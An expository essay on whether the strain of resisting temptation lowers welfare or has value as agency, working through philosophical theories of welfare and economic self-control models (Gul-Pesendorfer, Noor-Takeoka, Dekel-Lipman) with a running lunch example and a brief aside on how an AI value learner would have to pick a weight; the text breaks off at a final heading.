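# Is the strain of resisting temptation a welfare loss or a valued exercise of agency?

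## What could be lost or gained when someone resists a temptation?

A temptation is a pull towards an option that a person, on reflection, would rather not choose. She resists it successfully when she feels the pull and chooses against it. This usually involves some strain, meaning the felt effort, conflict and discomfort of holding out. Economists, psychologists and philosophers disagree about whether the strain makes her life go a little worse, makes no difference in itself, or is part of something worth having.

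The economics paper *Temptation and Self-Control* (Gul and Pesendorfer, 2001) begins with a woman deciding what to eat for lunch. In the morning, when she isn't hungry, she prefers a vegetarian dish because it is healthier. By lunchtime she will crave a hamburger. She can deal with the craving in advance by choosing a vegetarian restaurant, which keeps the hamburger off her menu (the set of options she will later choose from). Or she can go to a restaurant that serves both, feel the craving, and order the vegetarian dish anyway. If she does that, how good is the lunch for her compared with the same dish eaten without a struggle?

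### Four things to count

Welfare is how well a life, or an episode in it, goes for the person who lives it. A welfare score for this lunch could count the result (she ate the vegetarian dish, with whatever follows for her health), the pleasure she gave up by not having the hamburger, and the strain of wanting one thing and ordering another. It could also count the act of resisting, which may have some worth because she held to her own judgement despite the temptation.

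Small changes in the circumstances pull these apart.

| What happens | Result | Pleasure forgone | Strain | Act of resisting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| She craves the hamburger and orders the vegetarian dish | Vegetarian dish | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| She craves the hamburger, but the kitchen has run out | Vegetarian dish | Yes, though not by choice | Craving, but no conflict over what to order | No |
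| She feels no craving | Vegetarian dish | Little or none | No | No |
| She struggles and then orders the hamburger | Hamburger | No | Yes | A failed attempt |

She eats the same dish in three of these cases, so any difference among those three scores must come from the other columns.

If her morning judgement already took into account how much she would enjoy the hamburger, then the comparison of results includes that pleasure, and subtracting it again counts it twice. Strain is different from forgone pleasure, though the two are easy to confuse because people often struggle hardest over what they would most enjoy. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Well-Being* includes a case from the philosopher Derek Parfit, in which a drug causes a very strong desire for it every morning. Taking the drug gives no pleasure, and going without it causes quite severe suffering. An addict who holds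 out for a day forgoes no pleasure but goes through a great deal of strain.

### Strain on three theories of welfare

Philosophers usually sort theories of welfare into hedonism, desire theories and objective-list theories. These theories differ on what makes anything good for a person, so they also differ on how the strain of resisting temptation affects welfare.

For a hedonist, well-being is the greatest balance of pleasure over pain, so the strain reduces well-being by as much as it hurts. The utilitarian philosopher Jeremy Bentham measured pleasure and pain mainly by how long they last and how intense they are. By that measure, a pang that passes when the waiter leaves does the woman little harm, and an afternoon of thinking about hamburgers does more. Any pride she feels on the walk back to work counts as a gain. The act of resisting has no value of its own for the hedonist, so it would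 add nothing if it never affected anyone's experience.

Robert Nozick's experience machine thought experiment challenges that last claim. The machine would give a person whatever experiences she thought most valuable, without her knowing she was on it. Nozick thought that plugging in would be a big mistake, because we want to do certain things, not just experience doing them. Presumably the machine could supply the feeling of having turned down a hamburger. Anyone who thinks the woman would lack something if she had that feeling without actually turning one down believes that the act has worth beyond how it feels. Hedonists can accept that this intuition is forceful and explain it as a piece of common sense that people have good hedonistic reasons to keep. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy treats the matter as a stand-off and warns against dismissing hedonism because of this one case.

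On a desire theory, the woman's life goes well to the extent that she gets what she wants (economists tend to speak of preferences). The view owes its popularity to welfare economics. Pleasure and pain were hard to measure, so economists turned to preferences, which they thought they could infer from people's choices. The lunch case is difficult for the theory because the woman wants two incompatible things. A theorist who simply adds up satisfied desires has to say that Parfit's addict becomes better off every morning by satisfying a new desire for the drug, which hardly anyone believes. One solution is to give priority to desires about the shape of one's life as a whole, such as the desire not to be an addict, or to be someone who eats well.

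Once the theorist has done that, how the strain counts depends on the tempted person's attitude to it. If she would be glad to lose the craving altogether, she wants to be without the strain, and it counts against the lunch. If she is indifferent to the strain, it does not count. If she wants to be a person who can resist temptation, some strain may be part of what she wants.

Another repair looks to what she would want if she knew all the relevant facts. This comes close to reflective endorsement, which is a person's approval of a desire, choice or way of living after informed and calm consideration. But according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a desire theory, properly so called, requires her actually to have the desire. Suppose she doesn't value the struggle now but would if she thought it over. A theorist who says the struggle benefits her today is then relying on a list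 of things that are good for people whether or not they want them, rather than on her desires.

Objective-list theorists accept such lists openly. Knowledge and friendship are typical entries; the psychologist Martin Seligman has proposed accomplishment among others, and some philosophers include autonomy, understood as the informed and reflective living of one's own life. An exercise of will might go on the list too. Perfectionists, who explain the entries by the way they perfect human nature, can give a reason for putting it there. Aristotle took the characteristic activity of human beings to be the exercise of reason, and a woman who acts on her judgement against an appetite is exercising reason where it is hard to do so. (He also ranked temperance, which is acting well without contrary desires, above continence, which is acting well against them, so a perfectionist need not admire the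 struggle.)

Critics call these lists elitist because they credit people with goods they neither enjoy nor want. Some philosophers answer with a hybrid theory, in which an item on the list benefits a person only if she also enjoys or wants it. On this view, resisting temptation benefits someone who takes some satisfaction in holding out, but not someone who finds it merely miserable and has no wish to be good at it.

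### Well-being and agency

All of this concerns what is good *for her*. Her friends may admire her for passing up the hamburger, but they may be admiring a different kind of value. Giving money to charity may be morally good, but that leaves open whether it is good for the giver.

In *Well-Being, Agency and Freedom*, his 1984 Dewey Lectures, the economist and philosopher Amartya Sen looks at people from two perspectives, well-being and agency, and holds that neither can absorb the other. A person's agency goals are all the goals she has reason to adopt, which can include goals other than her own well-being. Frontline's *Capabilities, freedom and human development* describes the grid in which Sen later combined this distinction with a second one, between achieving something and being free to achieve it.

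With this distinction, two claims about the lunch that seem opposed can both be true. The strain may have lowered the woman's well-being, because ten minutes of craving and conflict were unpleasant and she got nothing from them. Resisting may also have been a success of her agency, because she pursued what she had reason to pursue despite the temptation. Well-being and agency diverge further if she avoids meat for the sake of animals, because then even the result she wanted lies largely outside her own welfare. The lunch may have been worse for her in every way even though she did exactly what she set out to do.

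The distinction shows only that both claims can be true. Someone could accept it and still think that the strain was trivial, or that an adult who orders vegetables has done nothing admirable. It also doesn't provide a way to weigh the two perspectives against each other, so anyone who wants to rate the lunch with a single number needs another source for the weights.

Sen's work on freedom addresses the narrower question of whether it matters that the diner made the choice herself. Sen (2020), in *Human Rights and Capabilities*, imagines a woman called Natasha who would choose to go out one evening, but whose authoritarian guardians order her to go out. She does what she would have done anyway, yet they have violated her freedom by imposing the action on her. A canteen manager who forced the vegetarian dish on the diner would wrong her in the same way. The philosopher Philip Pettit (2001)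 adds a milder case by distinguishing direct control, where a person's own choice settles what happens, from indirect control, where the outcome depends on how she would have chosen. If a friend who knows the diner's views orders for her, the friend respects her preference but leaves her nothing to resist.

Neither example shows that resistance has worth, since a woman with no craving also chooses her lunch freely. Fasting comes closer, and Sen (1987) uses it in *Freedom of Choice* to argue that choosing may itself be a valuable part of a life. A person who fasts and a person who has no food both go hungry, but only the one who could have eaten is fasting. "Self-denial is not possible when there is nothing to sacrifice," he writes. So he proposes describing what a person does together with the alternatives she had, which makes choosing *x* from many options a different achievement from choosing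 *x* when it is the only option. He allows that well-being might depend on achievements described this way, so the value of choosing need not belong only to agency.

If a restaurant stops serving a hamburger that tempts a diner but that she would not have ordered, theories disagree about whether she is better off. In standard consumer theory, as Sen describes it, she is as well off as before, because the option she would have chosen is still there. In Gul and Pesendorfer's model, she is better off. They assume that an option she does not choose can never add to her utility and may reduce it by tempting her, and their utility function subtracts utility for the self-control she needs to refuse the most tempting option. For Sen, she may be worse off, as a person who fasts loses something substantive when the food disappears even though he was not going to eat it. These conclusions rest on each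 theory's assumptions rather than on measurements of actual diners. Sen's example supports the value of having an alternative and refusing it. Whether the strain of refusing adds to that value is a separate question, since a person could fast without finding it hard.

### Ends, means and three positions

Some of the disagreement disappears once one asks whether the value at stake is intrinsic or instrumental. Something has intrinsic value if it is good in itself, and instrumental value if it is good as a means to something else. The Happier Lives Institute's *The philosophy of wellbeing* (2025) gives wealth as an example of a merely instrumental good and reserves the word "wellbeing" for what is intrinsically good for someone. Sen finds both kinds of argument among defenders of economic freedom. Milton Friedman defended the freedom to choose mainly because it is productive, while James Buchanan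 valued liberties independently of their results. Sen points out that freedom can have both kinds of value.

Resisting a temptation could be good in itself, good for its effects, or both. If turning down a hamburger today makes it easier to turn one down tomorrow, then today's strain has instrumental worth, in the way that sore muscles can lead to fitness. Whether practice works this way is an empirical question, and if it doesn't, resisting loses this instrumental worth but could still be good in itself. One way to tell which kind of worth someone sees in resisting is to have him imagine a woman turning down a hamburger at her last lunch before she moves to a country without them. If her struggle looks pointless to him, he was valuing the practice. Strain can also do instrumental harm, for instance by leaving her distracted at work all afternoon, and that harm is separate from the unpleasantness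 of the strain.

Three positions are then open on the score:

- **Strain as loss.** After everything else has gone into the score, the struggle still takes something off. The same dish without the craving would have been a better lunch.
- **Strain as neutral.** The struggle has no weight of its own. It may point to other losses, such as the pleasure forgone, but a score that already includes those should not change because choosing was hard.
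- **Strain as valued.** Resisting adds something to the lunch, either to her welfare or to what she achieved as an agent, and the difficulty is part of the reason.

The two views are more compatible than their labels suggest. One person can hold that the feeling of strain made the lunch worse and the act of resisting made it better, though she then has to say which effect is larger. The view that resisting is valuable also has a weak form, in which the strain is merely a drawback that comes with something good, and a strong form, in which an easier refusal would have been worth less.

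### Why a value learner has to pick a score

A value learner is an AI system that infers what people value from their choices, words and reactions, and acts on the result. Unlike a philosopher, it cannot leave the matter open. Suppose one books the woman's lunches. It has learned that she thinks the vegetarian dish is better, craves hamburgers at noon, and always resists the craving. It can book the vegetarian restaurant or the one that serves both, and she will eat the vegetarian dish at either.

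Suppose a system books lunch for a woman who would have to resist a hamburger at one restaurant but not at the other. If it treats the two restaurants as equal and lets walking distance decide, it gives her struggle a value of zero, which is the neutral position. If it sends her ten minutes further to keep the hamburger out of sight, it counts her strain as a loss. If it sends her ten minutes further to the restaurant that serves hamburgers, it counts resisting as a benefit. A designer who leaves resistance out of the system still takes a side in the dispute, because leaving it out has the same effect as setting its value to zero. The system could ask her, which would help, but it would still need a rule for how much more weight to give her answer at nine in the morning than her answer at noon. It could also spread its confidence over several values, but it would still have to choose a restaurant.

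## How does Gul and Pesendorfer's utility function count resistance as a loss?

Gul and Pesendorfer's utility function rates menus as the diner sees them in the morning, when she is choosing a restaurant, and it uses two numbers for each dish. Commitment utility, *u*, is how good the dish is for her when it is the only one available. Temptation utility, *v*, is how strongly the dish pulls at the moment of choice. The worth of a menu *A* is

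$$U(A) = \max_{x \in A}\,[u(x) + v(x)] \;-\; \max_{y \in A} v(y)$$

The menu's utility is the highest total of *u* and *v* for any dish on it, minus the highest *v* on the menu. She will order the dish with the highest total, but a different dish may have the highest *v*.

In an invented example, the vegetarian dish has a commitment utility of 10 and a temptation utility of 1, while the hamburger has 4 for both.

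| Menu | Highest *u* + *v* | Highest *v* | Worth of the menu |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vegetarian dish only | 11 | 1 | 10 |
| Hamburger only | 8 | 4 | 4 |
| Both | 11 (the dish) | 4 (the hamburger) | 7 |

At the restaurant that serves both, she orders the vegetarian dish, because 11 beats 8. She eats exactly what she would have eaten at the vegetarian restaurant, but the menu is worth 7 to her instead of 10. The missing 3 is the self-control cost. It equals the temptation utility of the hamburger she refused minus that of the dish she ordered. (Whether it measures the strain she feels is a separate question, and a disputed one.)

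When a menu has only one dish, the two *v* terms cancel. If she eats a hamburger because there is nothing else, its pull adds nothing and the lunch is worth 4. So *v* does not measure enjoyment, and any pleasure that matters to her considered view must already be in *u*. The self-control cost is therefore meant to be a loss in addition to the pleasure she gives up.

The loss from resisting also doesn't depend on what is at stake. If her doctor tells her that the vegetarian dish matters far more than she thought, its *u* might go up to 20, but the loss from refusing the same hamburger would still be 3.

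Whenever she resists, however, she is better off than if she had given in. Gul and Pesendorfer (2002), in *Self Control, Revealed Preference and Consumption Choice*, describe three possible outcomes with two options. If the better option is at least as tempting, she chooses it without conflict or penalty. If the worse option is more tempting but she resists it, she incurs what they call a "utility penalty". If the worse option is tempting enough, she gives in. Suppose the hamburger's temptation utility were 8. Its total would be 12, against 11 for the vegetarian dish, so she would order it, and the menu would be worth 12 − 8 = 4. She would incur no self-control penalty, but she would be 6 worse off than at the vegetarian restaurant because she ate the worse lunch. She resists only when the penalty for doing so is less than 6. Resistance counts as a loss only compared with a lunch where no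 hamburger was on offer.

### Where the numbers come from

In principle, these numbers come from the diner's choices between menus, including menus that depend on chance, rather than from her reports of how she feels. With the numbers above, she would be indifferent in the morning between the restaurant that serves both dishes and a coin toss that commits her to either the vegetarian dish or the hamburger, since the average of 10 and 4 is 7. A self-control cost of 3 therefore means that she would accept an even chance of having to eat the hamburger to avoid having to refuse it. The scale is arbitrary, and doubling every number would leave that trade unchanged.

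We can measure temptation utility by replacing the tempting option with another and seeing how much the menu's value changes. If replacing the hamburger with a cheese sandwich raised the menu's value from 7 to 8.5, and she still ordered the vegetarian dish, the sandwich would have a temptation utility of 2.5.

### The four axioms

Gul and Pesendorfer prove that a person's ranking of menus fits their formula exactly when it satisfies four axioms, which here means conditions on her preferences. Three of them adapt standard assumptions from the theory of choice under risk:

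- **Order.** She can compare any two menus, and her ranking never goes round in a circle.
- **Continuity.** Very small changes to what is on a menu don't make its place in her ranking jump.
- **Independence.** If she prefers one menu to another, she still prefers it when there is the same chance in both cases that she will end up with some third menu instead. A 30% chance that the restaurant is closed and she has to eat in the canteen shouldn't change which restaurant she would rather book. For menus, this also requires her not to care whether the chance event is settled before or after she orders.

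The fourth axiom, Set Betweenness, is the one about temptation. Suppose she likes menu *A* at least as much as menu *B*. Then a menu that combines them must rank somewhere between the two:

$$A \succeq B \;\Rightarrow\; A \succeq A \cup B \succeq B$$

The lunch numbers satisfy Set Betweenness, since 7 lies between 10 and 4. Someone who never feels temptation judges a menu by its best item, so she values the combined menu exactly as much as *A*. Set Betweenness allows the combined menu to be worse than *A*, but not better than *A* or worse than *B*.

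The lower limit follows from the assumption that only the most tempting option affects her. Suppose the hamburger is the most tempting item on either menu, and it is on menu *B*. She can order whatever she would have ordered from *B* from the combined menu, and doing so takes the same self-control, so the combined menu can't leave her worse off than *B*.

Gul and Pesendorfer derive the upper limit by assuming that an option she does not choose "cannot increase the utility of the decision-maker". When they extend the model to cover what she orders as well as where she goes, they again assume that ordering the vegetarian dish from a longer menu is never better than ordering it from a shorter one.

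Gul and Pesendorfer acknowledge that some plausible kinds of temptation violate Set Betweenness. Temptations might add up, so that three desserts are harder to resist than one, or a craving might come and go at random. They exclude these cases to keep the model close to standard theory. Dekel, Lipman and Rustichini object in *Temptation–Driven Preferences* that the axiom rules out interesting and possibly important forms of temptation. Their proposed replacement is more permissive, but it still requires that every menu contain an item the diner would rather commit to than keep the whole menu. That also excludes a diner who wants the hamburger on the menu so that she can turn it down.

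The model assumes that resistance is a loss. A woman who crosses town to a restaurant that serves hamburgers because she values refusing one would rank the menu with both dishes above the vegetarian dish alone, and the vegetarian dish alone above the hamburger alone. No choice of *u* and *v* can reproduce that ranking. This doesn't mean she is wrong about her own good, because Gul and Pesendorfer take people's choices as the standard of welfare. In their example, if a model predicts that smokers should prefer a higher cigarette tax and smokers vote against it, the vote is evidence against the model. By the same standard, the woman's trip would be evidence that their model doesn't fit her.

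### Adding a term for the worth of resisting

Without the assumption, resisting could have a worth of its own, *k*, added whenever she turns down the most tempting option. The menu with both dishes would then be worth 7 + *k*. If *k* is 1, the hamburger still makes her lunch worse, but by 2 instead of 3. If *k* is 3, she doesn't care whether it is on the menu. If *k* is 5, the menu is worth 12, and she prefers the restaurant that serves both dishes to the vegetarian one. The break-even value of *k* is always the self-control cost, so the more tempting the hamburger is, the larger *k* must be for her to want it on the menu.

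The extra term can also change what she orders. When the hamburger's temptation utility was 8, she gave in by a margin of 1, so any *k* above 1 would be enough for her to resist.

Only a *k* above 3 conflicts with Set Betweenness in the lunch example. With a smaller *k*, her ranking of these menus matches that of someone in the original model with a lower self-control cost. A diner with a cost of 3 and a *k* of 1 values the three menus at 10, 8 and 4, and so does a diner with a cost of 2 who places no value on resisting. An economist can infer the difference between the cost and *k* from these choices, but not either one separately. Measuring a self-control cost of 2 this way therefore doesn't show that resisting is worth nothing, since its value could be large as long as the full cost is 2 higher.

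A diner who picks the longer menu doesn't necessarily have a *k* above 3, either. She might already be craving a hamburger when she books, or want the extra option in case she changes her mind.

A fixed *k* is also too crude, because she would get all of it for refusing a hamburger only slightly more tempting than the vegetarian dish. The menu's value would jump from 10 to almost 10 + *k* as soon as she felt the slightest craving. This violates Continuity and isn't a believable account of achievement. It seems more natural for *k* to start at zero and grow with the temptation.

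If the value of resisting, *k*, were always twice the self-control cost, a hamburger with a self-control cost of 3 would make the menu worth 13, and one with a self-control cost of 5 would make it worth 15. She would then do best to look for the most tempting hamburger she could find, which few people who admire self-control would accept. If *k* instead grows quickly at first and then levels off as the self-control cost rises, a moderate temptation could improve her lunch while a severe one made it worse. That seems more plausible to me, but only evidence about people could settle it.

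### Models of pride, guilt and self-reputation

In some economic models, a choice affects how people see themselves, though these models don't simply add a reward for refusing a temptation. *Perfectionism and Choice* (Kopylov, 2012) starts from people who pay for a gym membership and don't go. A perfectionist may want to keep a virtuous option available even though she keeps failing to use it. Other perfectionists avoid important tasks because they fear judging their own performance badly. Kopylov's utility function therefore includes the emotional costs and benefits of perfectionism alongside self-control costs.

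Kopylov's model breaks with the idea that an unchosen option can never help, but the option that helps is the virtuous one. The perfectionist in this model is a woman who always orders the hamburger and still likes to see a vegetarian dish on the menu, whereas the term *k* was for a woman who orders the vegetarian dish and likes to see the hamburger.

Bénabou and Tirole (2004), in *Willpower and Personal Rules*, come closer to treating resistance as valuable. In their model, people don't know exactly how much willpower they have. They remember their past choices but don't accurately remember what they felt at the time, so they judge their willpower by what they did. A dieter who eats one dessert may conclude that she can't keep to a diet, which makes her more likely to eat the next one. Her fear of setting that precedent gives her a reason to refuse today's dessert that has little to do with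 the dessert itself.

In this model, the value of resisting is instrumental, because a good record helps to prevent future lapses. Self-restraint is therefore stronger when the situation will recur and when the person is more likely to remember a lapse. Refusing a hamburger at her last lunch before moving to a country without them would lose most of this value, unless she also took the refusal as a sign of how she would handle other temptations.

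The same mechanism can do harm. Someone who is afraid of looking weak to herself may treat every choice as a test of her will, even when little is at stake or restraint isn't good for her. Bénabou and Tirole use this to explain miserliness, workaholism and anorexia. They also cite an experiment by Kivetz and Simonson in which about a quarter of the subjects chose a treat, such as a massage or a fancy wine, over a cash prize of equal or greater value. These subjects explained that they would otherwise have spent the money on something like the rent. They were protecting themselves from too much restraint, so an observer who gave them credit for every refusal would misjudge their interests.

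Bénabou and Tirole describe their model as closely related to the work of Bodner and Prelec, in which a person may enjoy thinking of himself as generous and act generously to convince himself that he is. In the lunch example, she would enjoy refusing because it is evidence of her good character, whether or not it helped her with later temptations. This pleasure is closer to *k*, although she values her belief about herself rather than the act of resisting.

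Emotions can also count against resistance. *Emotional calibration of self-control* (Gómez-Miñambres and Schniter, 2017) models a person who feels effort, treated as a negative emotion, after resisting temptation and guilt after yielding to it. Both emotions affect what she does next, and she may alternate between indulging to make up for restraint and restraining herself to make up for indulgence.

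If emotions like these belong in the welfare score, choices between menus may not be enough to measure it. Bernheim, Kim and Taubinsky (2024), in *Welfare and the Act of Choosing*, argue that the usual method of inferring welfare from choice runs into fundamental difficulties when choosing itself causes guilt, pride or anxiety. The diner also makes a choice when she books the vegetarian restaurant, and she might feel sensible or cowardly about it. Her booking would then reflect how she feels about avoiding the test as well as how she expects to feel about taking it. Bernheim and colleagues therefore combine evidence from choices with reports of subjective well-being.

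### When large temptations cost disproportionately more

In the original formula, a temptation twice as far above the chosen dish costs twice as much to refuse. Noor and Takeoka (2010), in *Uphill self-control*, allow the cost to rise faster than that. They keep *u* and *v* but pass the gap in temptation utility through a convex function φ, meaning one that gets steeper as the gap grows:

$$W(A) = \max_{x \in A}\,\Big[u(x) - \varphi\big(\max_{y \in A} v(y) - v(x)\big)\Big]$$

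Suppose φ squares the gap in temptation utility and divides the result by 3. The ordinary hamburger's temptation utility is 3 higher than the vegetarian dish's, so refusing the hamburger still lowers utility by 3, and the menu with both still has a utility of 7. Now the restaurant adds a giant burger with a commitment utility of 0 and a temptation utility of 7.

| Order, with the giant burger on the menu | Worth with the original cost | Worth with the convex cost |
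|---|---|---|
| Vegetarian dish | 10 − 6 = 4 | 10 − 12 = −2 |
| Hamburger | 4 − 3 = 1 | 4 − 3 = 1 |
| Giant burger | 0 | 0 |

She still orders the vegetarian dish under the original cost, but under the convex cost she orders the ordinary hamburger, which she could refuse when it was the most tempting option. Noor and Takeoka give the example of a dieter who can skip dessert when the only one is small, but who settles for the small one when there is also a large one.

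The giant burger makes it hard to say whether she resisted. She turned down the most tempting option, which lowered her utility by 3, but she also ordered something she would rather not have eaten. If *k* is added to her utility whenever she refuses the most tempting option, she gets it here.

Convex costs conflict with Independence. Suppose there is an even chance that the kitchen will ignore her order and bring soup. Her choice between the vegetarian dish and the hamburger now matters only half the time, so the gap in temptation utility falls from 3 to 1.5. The original self-control cost also halves, to 1.5, but the convex cost falls to 0.75. With convex costs, uncertainty therefore makes the hamburger disproportionately easier to refuse. Noor and Takeoka say this could explain an experimental finding by Keren and Roelofsma, in which people who tended to choose a small immediate reward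 over a larger later one became more patient when both rewards were merely probable. They caution that further experiments are needed to show that convex costs explain such behaviour.

However, they keep Set Betweenness, so changing the shape of the cost affects how much she loses by resisting but doesn't let her gain.

### Taxes and the three costs of willpower

Counting resistance as a loss changes which policies look worthwhile. Suppose a tax makes the hamburger less tempting and lowers its temptation utility from 4 to 3. The diner orders the vegetarian dish both before and after the tax, so she pays none of it and sales figures show no change in what she eats, but the menu is now worth 8 to her instead of 7. If the strain has no weight of its own, she gains nothing. If resisting has a value that shrinks along with the temptation, some or all of the gain disappears.

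*Temptation and Taxation* (Krusell, Kuruşçu and Smith, 2003) applies Gul and Pesendorfer's approach to saving. In a consumer's considered view, in the two-period version of the model, tomorrow's consumption has a weight of δ relative to today's. She is tempted to give it a smaller weight, βδ, with β below 1, and compromises by acting on a weight halfway between the two. If δ is 1 and β is 0.5, she saves as though tomorrow's consumption mattered 0.75 times as much as today's.

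A consumer who felt no temptation, and whose considered view gave tomorrow a weight of 0.75, would save the same amount. In this two-period setting, as Krusell and colleagues note, the temptation term that the formula subtracts affects the consumer's welfare but not her behaviour. Without some other market failure, a subsidy would only distort the untempted consumer's saving, but Krusell and colleagues conclude that the best policy for consumers with temptation includes a subsidy to investment. Their case for the subsidy therefore depends on a claim about welfare that data on saving alone couldn't confirm in the two-period model.

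The legal scholar Lee Anne Fennell separates costs that the formula combines. Fennell (2011), in *Willpower Taxes*, distinguishes three:

- **Failure costs** come from making a worse choice than the person's own considered plan called for.
- **Exercise costs** come from exerting willpower, whether or not it succeeds.
- **Erosion costs** come from changes in willpower over time as a result of past exertions and their outcomes.

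Fennell compares failure costs and exercise costs to the costs of a dispute between a factory and its neighbours. The wrong party may get its way, and even if the dispute ends well, the parties have spent resources arguing. In the lunch example, eating the hamburger has a failure cost of 6 and refusing it has an exercise cost of 3. Someone who likes hamburgers and sees nothing wrong with eating them has neither cost, because willpower, as Fennell defines it, concerns only a person's ability to follow the plan she thinks best.

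On this model, a policy that reduces temptation helps the diner, but one that only raises the price of giving in may not. When the hamburger has a temptation utility of 8, she orders it and the menu is worth 4. If a fine lowers the hamburger's commitment utility from 4 to 2 but leaves its temptation utility unchanged, its total drops to 10, so she orders the vegetarian dish, whose total is 11. She never pays the fine, but the menu is now worth only 11 − 8 = 3, because she has replaced a failure cost of 6 with an exercise cost of 7. If the fine also lowered the hamburger's temptation utility by 2, the menu would be worth 5 and she would be better off.

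The two-period lunch can't include erosion costs because it ends when she orders. Bénabou and Tirole's model shows one way these costs could arise, since a lapse damages the record that supports later restraint. It also gives a reason for caution about taking the hamburger off the menu for her, because in their model a period of externally imposed control makes a person less likely to trust herself enough to test her will later.

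## Do people pay to avoid the struggle or to avoid giving in?

A diner may book a vegetarian restaurant because she wants to avoid the struggle of resisting a hamburger, or because she fears she will order one. Gul and Pesendorfer's formula describes someone who can resist but is worse off for having to. A diner who sometimes gives in, but loses nothing when she resists, can rank menus in exactly the same order.

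Dekel and Lipman (2012), in *Costly Self-Control and Random Self-Indulgence*, prove this by comparing the formula with an older model of temptation by the economist Robert Strotz. In Strotz's model, a person chooses a menu, and a later self with different preferences chooses from it. The later self exerts no self-control and takes whatever she wants most, so the model has no cost of self-control to subtract. Dekel and Lipman add uncertainty about how strong the temptation will be when she chooses.

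### Equal menu values without a cost of resisting

Suppose the diner orders whatever has the highest value of *v* + *t*·*u* at lunchtime. Here *t* is the weight her considered view gets that day, and it is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. She orders almost entirely by temptation utility when *t* is close to 0, while commitment utility counts nearly in full when *t* is close to 1. She feels no strain in either case. In the morning, she judges a menu only by the commitment utility of what she will end up eating, averaged over the possible values of *t*.

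At the restaurant that serves both dishes, the vegetarian dish scores 1 + 10*t* and the hamburger scores 4 + 4*t*. The scores are equal at *t* = 0.5. She orders the hamburger when *t* is lower and the vegetarian dish when it is higher, each half the time, so the menu is worth 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 4 = 7. The menu is also worth 7 in Gul and Pesendorfer's model, where she always orders the vegetarian dish and incurs a self-control cost of 3.

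The match doesn't depend on these particular numbers. Let *M*(*t*) be the highest score on a menu *A* for a given *t*, and let *x*<sub>t</sub> be the dish she orders:

$$M(t) = \max_{x \in A}\,[v(x) + t\,u(x)]$$

When *t* goes up slightly, *M* goes up because the commitment utility of the dish she is ordering gets more weight. She may also switch dishes, but at the moment of switching the two dishes have the same score, so the switch itself adds nothing. *M* therefore rises at the rate *u*(*x*<sub>t</sub>), a result known as the envelope theorem. Adding up the increases between *t* = 0 and *t* = 1 gives

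$$\int_0^1 u(x_t)\,dt \;=\; M(1) - M(0) \;=\; \max_{x \in A}\,[u(x) + v(x)] \;-\; \max_{y \in A} v(y)$$

The left side is the average commitment utility of what she eats, and the right side is Gul and Pesendorfer's formula. In the lunch example, *M* starts at 4, rises at a rate of 4 until it reaches 6 at *t* = 0.5, then rises at a rate of 10 until it reaches 11, for a total increase of 7.

The result holds for every menu. If the hamburger's temptation utility were 8, it would score higher than the vegetarian dish at every value of *t*, so she would always order it, and the menu would be worth 4 in both models.

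The missing 3 has a different source in each model. In Gul and Pesendorfer's model, she loses 3 at every lunch where she has to refuse the hamburger. In the other model, the 3 is the average loss from a 50% chance of eating a lunch that is 6 worse, so a day when she orders the vegetarian dish is worth the full 10 to her, however much the hamburger tempted her. Her bookings therefore fit both the view that resisting is a loss and the view that it doesn't affect her welfare.

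Dekel and Lipman show that a single ranking of menus is also compatible with infinitely many mixtures of giving in and resisting with strain. In one, the hamburger is irresistible on a quarter of days, and on the rest she refuses it, but the strain lowers her utility by 2.

| How often she gives in | Self-control cost when she resists | Worth of the menu with both dishes |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 3 | 10 − 3 = 7 |
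| A quarter of the time | 2 | 0.75 × 8 + 0.25 × 4 = 7 |
| Half the time | 0 | 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 4 = 7 |

An economist who saw only where she books lunch could put the cost of refusing a hamburger anywhere from 0 to 3.

The equivalence is limited in the other direction. Some diners who only fear giving in have rankings that no version of Gul and Pesendorfer's model can reproduce. If such a diner knew in advance exactly what *t* would be, the menu would be worth either 10 or 4 to her, and a tiny increase in temptation could lower it from 10 to 4. Gul and Pesendorfer's formula never jumps like that. Dekel and Lipman find that the two kinds of model match when the uncertainty about the strength of temptation is smooth enough. That seems a mild condition for a craving, since few people know in the morning exactly how hungry they will be at noon.

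### A struggle that doesn't count

The second model removes the cost of resisting by removing the struggle, which could look like a trick. But Bénabou and Pycia, in *Dynamic Inconsistency and Self-Control*, derive the same menu values from a model with a struggle at every lunch.

They begin with a person who either orders according to *u* + *v* or gives in completely and takes the most tempting item. If *x* is the dish that is best by *u* + *v*, and *y* is the most tempting one, her chance of giving in is

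$$p = \frac{v(y) - v(x)}{u(x) - u(y)}$$

For the lunch, this probability is 3 divided by 6, or 0.5, so the menu is again worth 7. Unlike the distribution of *t*, the probability changes with the menu. Bénabou and Pycia explain it by splitting the person into a Planner, who cares about *u* + *v*, and a Doer, who cares only about *v*. The names come from earlier work by Richard Thaler and Hersh Shefrin. Each uses mental resources to try to get their way, and their chance of winning equals their share of the total used.

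The Doer gains 3 if she eats the hamburger (4 instead of 1), and the Planner gains 3 if she eats the vegetarian dish (11 instead of 8). Because the stakes are equal, each spends 0.75 and wins half the time. Bénabou and Pycia extend the model to cues that make a temptation more vivid. If the smell of grilling made the Doer's spending twice as effective, the odds of giving in would rise from 1:1 to 2:1, and the same menu would be worth 6.

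The model does not subtract the resources spent in the contest from her welfare. When she books, she cares only about what she will end up eating. If she also subtracted what both sides spent, the menu would be worth 5.5, which no longer matches Gul and Pesendorfer's formula. So a person can find resisting effortful and still rank menus as the formula predicts purely because she might give in.

### What would tell the two apart

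One way to separate the models is to watch what she orders. At the restaurant with both dishes, Gul and Pesendorfer's diner orders the vegetarian dish every time, while the diner with a varying *t* orders it about half the time. Her orders aren't enough on their own either, because some pattern of varying temptation can usually explain them without any self-control cost. But Dekel and Lipman prove that if two diners agree about which single dishes are better and order the same things from every menu, the one with self-control costs has the stronger desire to commit herself in advance, so the two kinds of evidence together can separate the models.

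Two women might both know that they will always order the vegetarian dish, even when a hamburger is on the menu. One cares only about what she eats, so she values a vegetarian restaurant and one that also serves hamburgers equally, and wouldn't walk an extra metre to avoid the second. The other finds it a strain to resist the hamburger, and would walk some distance to avoid it. To tell whether people want to avoid the struggle itself, we can therefore look for someone who gives something up to avoid a temptation she would have resisted.

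In ordinary life, we rarely learn what someone would have chosen if tempted. If a woman books a vegetarian restaurant, nobody finds out what she would have ordered at one that serves hamburgers. Her expectations also matter, because she might not trust herself to resist even if she always does. She would then pay to avoid the hamburger only because she feared giving in, and an observer who knew only that she always resists would wrongly conclude that she finds resisting painful.

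### Dieters who bid to have a snack removed

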